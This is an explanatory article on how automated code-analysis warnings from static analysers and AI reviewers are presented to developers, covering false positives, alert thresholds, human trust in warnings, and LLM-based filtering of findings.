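# Presenting automated code-analysis warnings to developers

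## What a code-analysis warning is and why people ignore it

A code-analysis warning is a message telling a software developer that a program has detected a possible defect in source code. Most such warnings come from static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. Compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can execute, do a little static analysis, and dedicated tools do more. A Google book chapter on the company's own practice lists arithmetic that overflows, tests that never run and malformed logging statements among the things static analysis can catch. More recently, warnings have also come from AI reviewers, which are systems built on language models that read a code change and comment on it or judge it. They typically work on pull requests, the code changes that developers submit for review before they are merged into the shared code.

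Developers do not act on a large share of the warnings that code-analysis tools report. Some of these warnings are wrong, but developers also ignore correct ones. Telling the two apart requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn by following a single warning from start to finish.

### One warning, from detection to response

In the expression `getUser(id).email`, the function `getUser` looks up a user by number and returns a record, and `.email` reads the email address from that record. If no user has that number, `getUser` returns null, a value that means "nothing here". In many languages, reading an email address from null crashes the program. Programmers call this error a null-pointer dereference.

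A rule-based tool treats the defect as a path through the program. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) formalises the procedure as a function of two places in the code: the source, where the null can originate (here, a `return null` somewhere inside `getUser`), and the sink, where it does damage (here, `.email`). The function returns TRUE if the program could execute some path from source to sink, and FALSE otherwise. When it returns TRUE, the tool has a finding, meaning one possible defect it has detected, whether or not anybody ever sees it.

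A finding becomes a warning only when the tool shows it to a developer. Many findings are never shown. For example, someone may have turned off the rule, or the tool may show only findings on lines that the pull request changes. When a finding is shown, the developer sees a message beside the line, such as "Possible null dereference: getUser(id) may return null".

The developer may then fix the code by adding a check for null, dismiss the warning by closing it without changing the code, suppress it, or overlook it. Suppressing a warning means recording an instruction, in the code or in a separate ignore list, that the tool should stop reporting it. A suppression is weak evidence that the tool was wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), a study of a widely used security analyser, summarises earlier work in which developers suppressed warnings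 not only because they were mistaken, but also because of imprecise messages, bad configuration, third-party code, or a decision of their own.

An AI reviewer might comment on the same line in prose, such as "If no user matches this id, the request will crash; consider returning a 'not found' error", perhaps with a replacement ready to apply. It may also give a verdict on the whole change, such as accept or reject. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, somebody on the project can then mark the comment thread as resolved, whether or not anyone has fixed the defect. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 54,700 AI review comments from open-source Python projects. Of the 15,652 that stayed unresolved, only 1,056 had received a reply. For the rest, the record doesn't show whether a developer read the comment and rejected it or never read it.

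### Where false positives come from

A false positive is a finding that reports a defect the code does not have. A false negative is a defect the tool is meant to find but misses. Precision is the share of findings that are real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the tool reports.

If the developer has written `if (userExists(id))` just above the line in question, the crash can no longer happen in normal operation. To work that out, the tool must establish that `getUser` cannot return null when `userExists` returns true, and the two functions may sit in different files, query a database and contain branches of their own. Ten two-way branches in a row make 1,024 possible routes. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* says the difficulty grows exponentially with long call chains and nested conditions, and notes that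 established analysers such as CodeQL and Infer keep the problem manageable by over-approximating, which means counting some impossible routes as possible. On this line, the result is a warning about a crash that cannot occur.

A tool that assumed every check worked would give no warning here, but it would also give none in the program where `userExists` consults an out-of-date list. Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but Umann and Porkoláb point out in *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?*, a 2025 review of developer surveys, that eliminating all false positives and all false negatives is theoretically impossible. Someone therefore has to choose which error to tolerate, and security tools usually tolerate false alarms.

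*ZeroFalse* (2025), which presents a system for filtering such alarms, lists four recurring causes, any of which could apply to the running example. The tool may follow an infeasible path, as above. It may fail to recognise a safeguard that the developers wrote themselves. It may treat all calls to `getUser` alike, including calls from places where null is impossible. Or it may lack an accurate description of the library that `getUser` relies on.

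False warnings can far outnumber real ones. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined warnings at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, where developers review every warning and a second reviewer rechecks the ones they reject. Of the 433 warnings in the final dataset, 328 (76%) were false. The share exceeded 90% when the researchers included records they had discarded for missing code. They attribute this to a deliberate preference for recall over precision. These figures come from one company, and tools tuned differently produce a far lower share of false warnings. The next section covers the numerical limits that organisations set.

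Caution is only part of the reason that tools raise false positives. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) traced false positives from security analysers for the programming language Rust to their causes. Improper implementation of the analysis techniques accounted for 45.4%, mishandled language features for 40.3%, and overly simple patterns for 14.3%. In one group of 208 false positives, 93 arose because the tools ignored locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. These faults are fixable, though mostly not by rewording the rules.

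An AI reviewer goes wrong for other reasons. A language model generates a comment that is plausible given its input, without having to trace a path from source to sink, and it cannot take account of anything missing from that input. If the `userExists` check is in a calling function that the pull request does not touch, a model that receives only the changed lines has no evidence of the check. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual limitation of earlier systems, which often analysed snippets in isolation. CodeRabbit, the commercial reviewer studied in the paper, uses the structure of the whole repository, past issues and the output of more than 25 other analysis tools. This context should help a good deal, but the paper opens with an example of a developer telling CodeRabbit that the change it suggested was already there.

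The other problem is that AI reviewers can make things up. One might comment that `getUser(id).email` breaks a project rule against reading addresses without a permission check, when the project has no such rule. Lin and colleagues note that benchmark studies have found "hallucinated" automated reviews, which are inconsistent with the code change or its context. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) cites related work in which language models appeared to detect vulnerabilities in code that did not contain enough evidence to support that conclusion.

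A path-based tool can list the steps from `return null` to `.email`, and a developer who knows about `userExists` can point to the step that fails. When a warning is based on an invented rule, there is no faulty step to find, so the developer has to confirm that the rule does not exist.

### Three complaints under one name

Developers call all sorts of things false positives, and at least three separate complaints hide under the term.

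Sometimes the reported defect does not exist. The `userExists` check is in place and works, so the warning is wrong. Strictly speaking, only this kind of warning is a "false positive".

Sometimes the defect exists but never matters. The program would crash if another process deleted the user between the `userExists` check and the call to `getUser`, but this will never happen if the company never deletes user records. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 article, lists bugs that are theoretically possible but do not show up in practice among six reasons why engineers ignore warnings. In one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a tool for the Java language. They filed bug reports for 44% of them and fixed 16%; many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing.

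Security tools also report weaknesses that no attacker can reach, and these do no harm. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 papers presenting static security analysers and found that only 11.8% claimed to have detected an exploitable vulnerability, while 18.3% reported vulnerabilities that the developers of the affected software had confirmed or that had received an official identifier. They conclude that the vulnerabilities these tools detect are rarely exploitable. The count doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a paper that makes no claim about exploitability may not have tested it.

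Sometimes the defect is real but the developer doesn't want the warning. The line may belong to a one-off script that its author wants to stop when a user is missing. Or the pull request may only rename variables, and its author doesn't intend to fix an old lookup. Developers may complain about such warnings more often than about false positives in the strict sense. Umann and Porkoláb summarise a 2016 survey of 375 Microsoft developers, who ranked unsuitable checks switched on by default as the biggest difficulty with program analysers, followed by bad warning messages and then too many false positives.

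Developers reject AI reviewers' comments for the same mix of reasons. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 discussions of unresolved AI comments into ten patterns, and the two most common were incorrect suggestions and deliberate design decisions by the developers. Lin and colleagues divide rejected CodeRabbit comments into those that were invalid and those that clashed with the developer's intent or coding practice. However, their "invalid" group includes redundant and out-of-scope comments as well as false positives, so its size cannot be used as an error rate.

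Google avoids the sorting problem with a definition based on what the developer does. An effective false positive is a warning on which the developer chose to take no positive action, whether or not it was technically correct. For example, a Google check for Java flags calls to a method named `contains` on a hash table, because the developer may have meant to search the keys and the method searches the values. If the developer did mean to search the values, the warning is wrong. But if they still switch to the clearer name `containsValue`, it is not an effective false positive. Conversely, a correct warning that `getUser(id).email` will crash is an effective false positive if the developer misreads the message and moves on.

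The definition suits a team that wants people to keep using its tool, because developers react to a correct warning they think is useless much as they react to a wrong one. It is a weak guide to whether the tool is right, because it treats a warning about a real crash that the developer was too hurried to look into the same as a warning about a crash that can't happen.

### What developers complain of, by count of papers

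*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on tools that scan source code for vulnerabilities. Over two-thirds of the papers cited false positives as a recurring problem. The next most common complaint, cited by just over half as many papers, was poor output: long, minimally formatted text files that developers have little wish to read. After that came time-consuming setup and the manual effort of fixing things.

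Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2026), in *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management*, used stricter inclusion criteria and found a more even balance between tool problems and organisational ones. They included only studies that had collected data directly from people working in industry, and found 57 published between 2010 and 2025. Of these, 42 reported difficulties in adopting, using or integrating tools, most often feedback that developers could not interpret, poor fit with the way teams work, and noisy or inaccurate detection. Some of the 57 studies describe alert fatigue, a lasting decline in appropriate responses that people attribute to the number or repetition of alerts. But 40 reported organisational obstacles such as too little time, too little security expertise and uncertainty over who was responsible for a vulnerability. Developers with no time set aside for security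 work may ignore even accurate warnings.

The two tallies do not really conflict. Wadhams and colleagues counted mentions of problems in papers about scanning tools, and they say this measures how widely a problem comes up, not how severe it is. Kholoosi and colleagues covered everything from detecting a vulnerability to disclosing it publicly, and their underlying evidence is mostly questionnaires and interviews. Both therefore record what people say bothers them rather than how developers behave when a warning appears.

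Researchers who build the tools seem to pay much less attention to how a warning reads. Of the 246 papers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed, 99 discussed limitations of the analyser. The most common limitation was approximation, which 52 papers mentioned, while only 4 mentioned the presentation of results. Only 3 papers reported controlled experiments on usability.

### Two opposite failures

Most of these complaints are about developers dismissing true warnings. For example, `getUser(id).email` crashes for some users and the tool reported it, but the developer had seen too many false null warnings that month to look closely at another.

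The opposite failure is overreliance, known in medical studies as automation bias. It means following a tool's output, or trusting its silence, when one's own check would have shown it was wrong. It can take two forms. Compliance is acting when the tool warns. A developer who complies too readily might add a null check to the one-off script, which would then silently skip missing users when it should have stopped. Reliance is not checking when the tool is silent or approves. Its risk depends partly on the tool's recall and partly on the base rate, which is the share of changes that contain a defect before any tool has checked them. An AI reviewer's "accept" on a pull request containing `getUser(id).email` invites reliance, and if the reviewer missed the possible null, a developer who skips the check gets no warning about it.

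## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed defects

A team can usually reduce false warnings by having its tool report only the defects for which it has strong evidence, but the tool will then miss more real defects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, treats this trade-off as a choice of where to set a threshold.

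A tool can give every code change a score for how suspicious it looks. Defective changes tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. A change containing `getUser(id).email` may score high even though a `userExists` check protects it, and a change that will crash may score low because the null arises somewhere unusual. Someone picks a threshold, and the tool warns about every change that scores above it. If a change is defective, a warning is a hit and the absence of one is a miss. If the change is sound, a warning is a false alarm and the absence of one is a correct rejection.

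Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. Neither change improves the tool's ability to distinguish defects from harmless code, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity. Only better analysis or better filtering of the findings can improve sensitivity. Many tools have no single score to adjust, but a team still raises the threshold when it switches off a noisy rule or tells an AI reviewer to comment only when the evidence is strong.

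### The same tool at two settings

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, a base rate of 5%. The table uses invented but plausible figures to compare a lenient setting with a strict one.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Sound changes flagged | 95 of 950 (10%) | 9.5 of 950 on average (1%) |
| Precision | 30% | 76% |
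| Defective changes among those not flagged | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 20 of about 960 (2.1%) |

With the lenient setting, 70% of warnings are false, even though it catches four-fifths of the defects and wrongly flags only a tenth of the sound changes. This is because there are 19 sound changes for every defective one. The base rate of defects matters as much as the tool does. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes were defective, the lenient setting would produce 8 true warnings and 99 false ones, a precision of 7%. If 200 were defective, precision would be 67%. Precision measured on a test set full of defects is therefore a poor guide to precision on code that is mostly sound.

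The phrase "false positive rate" has two meanings. In signal detection theory, it means the share of sound cases that the tool flags, which is 10% at the lenient setting in the example. Developers usually mean the share of warnings that are false, which is 70% at the same setting. Software companies use the developers' meaning when they set limits on the rate.

### When one more warning is worth showing

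A single warning is worth showing if the probability that the defect is real, multiplied by the time saved by catching it now, exceeds the time it takes to check the warning. If checking takes 10 minutes and an early catch saves 2 hours, the break-even probability is 10 divided by 120, or about 8%, which is one real defect in every twelve warnings.

The ten minutes are realistic, since GrammaTech's *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments* (2023), a white paper from a company that sells such tools, gives that as the average time to assess a warning. Its other assumptions push the break-even point much lower. The paper assumes that a defect takes 4 hours to fix early and 20 hours after release, that labour costs $75 an hour, and that each defect left in the product has a 5% chance of causing a $40,000 incident. On those figures, catching a defect early saves $3,200 and checking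 a warning costs $12.50. A warning would then be worth showing if it had a 0.4% chance of being right, or 1 in 250, though few developers would put up with a tool that was right so rarely.

The rule applies to the warnings added by a more lenient setting, not to the average across all warnings. In the table, moving from the strict setting to the lenient one adds 10 true warnings and about 85 false ones, so roughly 10% of the additional warnings are real, just above the 8% break-even point. Checking them takes about 16 hours and catching the extra defects saves 20, so the team gains 4 hours per 1,000 changes.

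This gain depends on developers reading the 135th warning as carefully as the first. If the additional false warnings lead them to dismiss just three of the 40 real ones, the team loses up to 6 hours and would have done better with the strict setting. A false warning takes minutes to check and may also reduce the attention developers give to later warnings. If each one also caused an average loss of one hour through real defects that developers later overlook, the break-even probability would rise from 8% to 39%. The one-hour figure is invented, and a team would find the true one hard to measure, but even a modest loss of attention raises the break-even probability substantially.

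GrammaTech builds this loss into its model by assuming that people recognise a smaller share of the true warnings as precision falls. It then compares three hypothetical tools on a program with 100 undetected defects. Tool A has 60% recall and 50% precision, tool B has 30% and 80%, and tool C has 95% and 10%. Tool A leaves the fewest defects in the program, and tool C doesn't quite pay for itself. Tool C's poor result comes almost entirely from the assumed loss of recognition, because 950 checks at $12.50 each would cost under $12,000, while catching 95 defects early would be worth about $300,000. GrammaTech calls the model a coarse approximation.

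The paper also reports that the company's customers almost always prefer 40 real defects with 10 false positives to 50 real defects with 50 false positives. Of the additional 50 warnings, 20% are real, well above the 8% break-even point. Customers may be right that the noise would do harm beyond the time spent checking it. They may also be giving too much weight to an immediate annoyance and too little to a bug that might never appear, and GrammaTech allows for both explanations.

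### Compliance and reliance in the laboratory

Most evidence on how false alarms affect attention comes from experiments outside software. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a visual detection task resembling the control of a production plant, with a warning light of varying accuracy. The students only partly adjusted to the light's accuracy and kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. The results suggested that trust in a warning system might take two forms, compliance when it warns and reliance when it is silent. Meyer developed this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

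A perfectly rational user would base compliance (acting on a warning) on the tool's precision, and reliance (relaxing when there is no warning) on how often code without a warning contains a defect. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, tested this prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. One group had no help. The others heard a synthesised voice when the aid detected a failure, and the aid's accuracy differed between groups over 80 trials, half of which contained a failure:

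- The perfect aid made no errors.
- The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one.
- The miss-prone aid never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Both flawed aids were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect. People using the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond when it correctly announced a failure, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect aid and 0.37 for the miss-prone one. They had apparently learned to check the gauge before acting. Misses did not reduce compliance with the aid's alarms, but they did reduce reliance on its silence. When the aid was silent and nothing was wrong, people with the miss-prone aid agreed with it 82% of the time, compared with 92% for those with the false-alarm-prone aid.

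False alarms also reduced reliance, which the rational account does not predict. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But even then, they tracked the target worse than people with the perfect aid, presumably because they were still glancing at the gauge. Overall, they detected failures more slowly and less accurately than people with no aid. Despite their extra caution, they still agreed with about a third of the aid's false alarms.

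Each group had only about eight people, and the task differed from code review in important ways. Half of the trials contained a failure, and checking the gauge took seconds. The screen also showed after each trial whether the response had been right, whereas a developer may never learn whether a dismissed warning was true.

The asymmetry does reappear in an experiment with less extreme aids. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to spot the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, a red cue signalled that the digit was there or a green cue that it was not, and either cue could be wrong. They measured how far the cues shifted people's judgements from those they made with no cue. When green cues were right 75% of the time rather than 95%, compliance with the red cues did not change. But when red cues were right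 only 75% of the time, people stopped relying on the green cues altogether, even though these were right 90% of the time.

If the same holds for developers, too many false warnings would also lead them to stop relying on the absence of a warning and check unflagged code as if they had never run the tool on it. This wastes effort if the tool is good, but protects against overreliance if it is poor.

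Participants in this experiment trusted even the better cues too little. In the groups where one colour of cue was right 95% of the time and the other 90%, people would have scored higher by always following the cues than they did by combining them with their own judgement.

### How accurate an aid must be to help

A popular rule of thumb, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, holds that an aid must be right at least 70% of the time to be better than none. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid, from 16 studies, and scored each by whether the aid had made a statistically significant difference for better or worse. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning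 the share of all cases it judged correctly. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its significance. They estimated the crossover at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies, both from one research group, showed any harm, and without them there would have been no crossover to estimate. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability in a single task and found that the two more reliable aids improved people's ability to tell signals from non-signals. That result is compatible with a crossover below 85%, but doesn't show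 where it would be.

Even if the 70% figure were well established, it would be of little use for code review, because reliability counts correct silences, where a tool rightly gives no warning. In the table, the lenient setting judges 89.5% of changes correctly and the strict setting 97%, but a tool that never warned about anything would score 95%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It easily passed their criterion when they counted a large set of correct silences and failed when they counted none. The 70% figure is therefore not a minimum for precision and does not justify letting 30% of warnings be false.

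### Crying wolf at work

If false alarms reduce compliance, people who hear many of them at work should eventually ignore true ones or respond to them late. Air traffic control is a good place to look for this "cry wolf" effect because controllers receive automatic alerts when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, and many of the alerts are false.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 real-world alerts. They found that 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers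 five facilities and reports that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more losses of safe separation. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the frequency and timing of air traffic controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres were nuisances. A count of ignored alerts alone would have given a different impression. A controller who leaves an alert unanswered may have stopped listening, or may have already dealt with the problem. Distinguishing between these cases requires a separate judgement of whether each alert was true.

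These results are evidence against a simple rule that people stop responding once false alarms pass a certain share. They are weaker evidence about developers, whose situation differs from that of controllers. Controllers watch the aircraft continuously and often know about a conflict before the alert, whereas a developer who had noticed that `getUser(id)` could return null would probably not have written `getUser(id).email`. Controllers are also held responsible for any collision, and they can check an alert by looking at a screen already in front of them.

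Software companies have reported that false warnings make developers lose trust in a tool. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Google stopped posting FindBugs warnings in code reviews in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool. The makers of Coverity, a commercial static analyser, found that problems arose easily once more than about 30% of warnings were false. People ignored the tool, then labelled complicated true warnings false because they no longer trusted it, which lowered their trust further. A few false warnings at the start of the list could be enough to turn people against the tool. These accounts are practitioners' recollections and have no comparison group, but the practitioners had watched many teams use their tools.

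### The limits that developers and companies set

In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked 375 Microsoft developers for the highest share of false warnings they would tolerate. About 90% would accept 5% false warnings, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. The paper advises toolmakers to aim for no more than 15–20%, which is generous to toolmakers, since more than half of the respondents would not accept 15%.

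The same developers split almost evenly when the question stated the trade-off, with 49.3% preferring fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real issues and 50.7% preferring to find more real issues and deal with the false positives. Yet when they ranked their difficulties with existing tools, "too many false positives" came far above "misses too many issues". Developers see every false warning but may never find out about a defect the tool missed. The effort of checking also matters, as 55% said they would be more willing to accept false positives that were easy to recognise than false positives in the analysis of critical code.

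Companies have settled on similar limits. Christakis and Bird report that Coverity's designers aim for under 20% false positives in their established checks, and typically give up some real bugs to get there. Google allows up to 10% effective false positives in checks that appear in code review, but none in the compiler, where a mistaken report would stop the developer's work. According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, its first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

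A 10% limit is hard to meet when defects are rare. At the strict setting in the table, 24% of warnings are false, which would exceed both Google's limit and Coverity's. To reach 90% precision while catching 30 of the 50 defects, the tool could flag only about 3 of the 950 sound changes. Google's limit may be easier or harder to meet than this calculation suggests, because Google counts effective false positives.

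Google's limit depends on what developers do, while the Microsoft percentages are based on what developers say they would tolerate. A developer who names 5% in a survey may keep using a tool that is wrong far more often, especially if the team requires it. Christakis and Bird conclude that high false-positive rates lead to disuse, and one respondent wrote that many colleagues ignored their team's analyser for that reason. But only 9% of respondents had stopped using program analysis altogether. Their three main reasons were that the team no longer required it, that they had moved to a team or company that didn't use it, and that they could not find an analyser that fit their needs, often because of the programming language they worked in.

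## Filtering, grouping and ranking findings

A team with a noisy tool can filter and organize its findings before developers see them, without changing the tool's settings. A typical sequence is to remove duplicates, drop findings outside the changed code, check each remaining finding a second time, score it, rank or group what is left, and cap the number shown. Every step can discard real defects along with false alarms, and the losses compound. If each of five steps keeps 95% of the real defects that reach it, only about 77% remain at the end.

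### How accurate AI reviewers are before filtering

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many known bugs AI reviewers find. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. For each bug, the AI reviewer received the pull request containing it, with no hint that anything was wrong, and listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models then judged whether any finding matched the known bug.

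The best reviewer, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, reached 47.7%. Opus 5 did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge (79.6%) than on bugs they had missed (64.2%). Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private repositories at a large company, where far fewer of the bugs were visible from the changed lines alone.

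These figures measure only recall. Opus 5 produced roughly six findings per change, and the researchers did not check whether the findings that didn't match the known bug were real problems.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested how often models reject correct code. Five models were given more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the description. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. The share of buggy solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. In effect, the longer prompts made it more likely to reject code, whether correct or buggy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet shifted the same way, from 26% to 36%, but a small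 Mistral model became more lenient when it had to explain its answer.

The models gave 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half cited a supposed flaw in the logic, often without an input that would expose it, and another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the description. Some of the other rejections may have been reasonable readings of a vague description. The models are also old, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current reviewer would reject a sound pull request. The effect of the prompt is the more useful result, because most AI reviewers have to explain their comments and many propose fixes.

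### Duplicates and findings outside the change

Duplicate findings appear when two rules match the same fault, when a developer repeats a mistake across several files, or when a team runs several AI reviewers on one change. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% of developers reported too many AI comments and 16% reported duplicates. Developers found multiple review passes very useful for precision, though some noted that the passes could catch the same issue.

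ByteDance's AI code reviewer merges similar comments automatically. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reviewer converts each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups comments whose lists are close, and keeps one at random from each group. This can hide a real defect. If one file contains `getUser(id).email` and another contains `getUser(id).phone`, the comments on them will be almost identical, but each line needs its own null check. A merged comment that lists both places would avoid this problem.

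Dropping findings on lines that a pull request does not touch spares its author from dealing with old problems, but the change can also break code elsewhere. Suppose a pull request makes `getUser` return null where it used to raise an error. The crash will now happen in an unchanged file that reads `.email` from the result, and a filter that keeps only findings on changed lines will discard the warning. It is safer to run the analyser before and after the change and keep every new finding, wherever it appears.

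### Checking an analyser's findings with a language model

In the second check, a language model receives a static analyser's warning with the relevant code and decides whether the reported defect can occur. For `getUser(id).email`, the model would need the code of `userExists` as well as the flagged line.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* compared several ways of filtering warnings with LLMs, using 433 warnings from Tencent, of which 105 were real. Giving a model the code and asking it whether a warning was real only slightly raised the share of real warnings, from 24% with no filter to 26–29% of those it kept. Instructions to reason step by step did not help.

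Methods that combined the model with static analysis did far better. The best, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold along the path, then uses the model to gather context and assess whether the program could satisfy them. Depending on the model, it removed 94–98% of the false warnings and kept 75–88% of the real ones. Most of the methods did worst on null-pointer warnings, the kind in the running example.

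Across all the methods, a check cost at most $0.12 and took under two minutes on average, while a person needs 10 to 20 minutes. The paper suggests that LLM4PFA could replace at least one of Tencent's two rounds of human review without compromising reliability. That is plausible only if a person still looks at the warnings the model rejects, because the version the paper recommends for this, which uses DeepSeek-R1, rejected about 15 of the 105 real bugs.

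### Checking an AI reviewer's own comments

ByteDance's system has one model that looks for violations of 219 review rules and a second that decides whether to keep each comment. An AI reviewer's comment usually comes without a path to verify, so the second model rereads the code alongside the comment and answers yes or no. This check is meant to catch invented problems, such as a comment telling a developer to remove an underscore from a variable name that had none.

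The table gives results from both companies. Tencent's recall starts at 100% because it counts only bugs that the analyser had already flagged.

| Second check | Precision | Recall | Real defects discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 24% → 93% | 100% → 75% | 26 of 105 |
| Tencent, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 24% → 83% | 100% → 88% | 13 of 105 |
| ByteDance, all comments | 57% → 66% | 46% → 40% | 44 of 349 |
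| ByteDance, code defects only | 54% → 69% | 44% → 34% | 30 of 132 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. By the same calculation, ByteDance's filter discarded 147 comments, of which 103 were wrong and 44 were right. So 30% of the discarded comments were correct, and most of those were about code defects rather than style. That share would probably be lower in daily use, because more than half of the test cases contained a violation. It is also somewhat uncertain which comments were right, because ByteDance used the same underlying model to write the comments, filter them and mark the results.

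ByteDance accepts the loss because it found that developers faced with many comments tend to ignore them all. It made the same choice when it had the second model decide first and give its reasons afterwards. In a separate test, this version had 69% recall and 77% precision and took 1.7 seconds per comment, while a version that reasoned before deciding had 82% recall and 66% precision and took 31 seconds.

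A second pass can also add findings. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had a second agent improve the first agent's review. Recall in the first five findings rose from 65.6% to 67.1% for bugs caught before the merge and from 49.0% to 52.0% for those caught later. The cost about doubled.

Neither kind of second pass helps much if the same thing misleads both models. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both said it worked. A second model reading the same text could easily make the same mistake.

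Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's description. Jin and Chen built a filter for cases where a model rejects a program and proposes a fix. It runs both versions on a set of tests and overturns the rejection if both pass and behave identically. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 71% to 23%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose from zero to 1.8%. However, the filter had a large advantage because it could use the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key, whereas a real pull request has only the tests its team has written.

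### Why precision alone flatters a filter

The lenient setting in the previous section's example produced 135 findings, of which 40 were real. The table shows what three invented filters, each stricter than the last, might leave.

| Filter | Real findings kept | False findings kept | Precision | Real findings dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 30% | 0 |
| Mild | 36 | 24 | 60% | 4 |
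| Strict | 24 | 6 | 80% | 16 |
| Very strict | 9 | 1 | 90% | 31 |

Judged on precision alone, the very strict filter is the best, even though it drops 31 of the 40 real defects. Precision is calculated only from the findings that remain, so it doesn't account for the real defects a filter discards. Moving from the strict filter to the very strict one discards 20 more findings, 15 of them real, but raises precision from 80% to 90%. Precision rises whenever the discarded findings contain a smaller share of real defects than the set they came from. Here, 75% of the discarded findings were real, compared with 80% of the strict filter's output.

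Overall accuracy can also mislead, as it did for the tool that never warned about anything. In the Tencent study, an older model called LineVul reached 76% accuracy by calling every warning false. To find out what real problems a filter is removing, a team has to manually check a random sample of the discarded findings.

### Correcting the rule

A filter based on a language model has to run again after every scan. If the same false positive keeps coming back, correcting the rule that produces it may be more efficient. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* tested this on Java projects with known vulnerabilities, reviewing 50 false positives from each of the ten CodeQL rules that produced the most.

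In 36.6% of the 500 cases, CodeQL missed a check or constraint that made the code safe, as it would if it overlooked `userExists`. Another 29.4% were in code that attackers could not reach in production, such as tests and offline tools. In 27.6%, CodeQL misjudged who could control a value or see the output. For example, it reported that a web request could influence a file path in Apache Kylin, a data analysis system, but only administrators could make such a request. The rest were errors about locks (5%) and about what a called function does with the data (1.4%). A team using CodeQL would see a different mix, because one rule, about untrusted text reaching log files, produced 60% of the false warnings but only a tenth of the sample.

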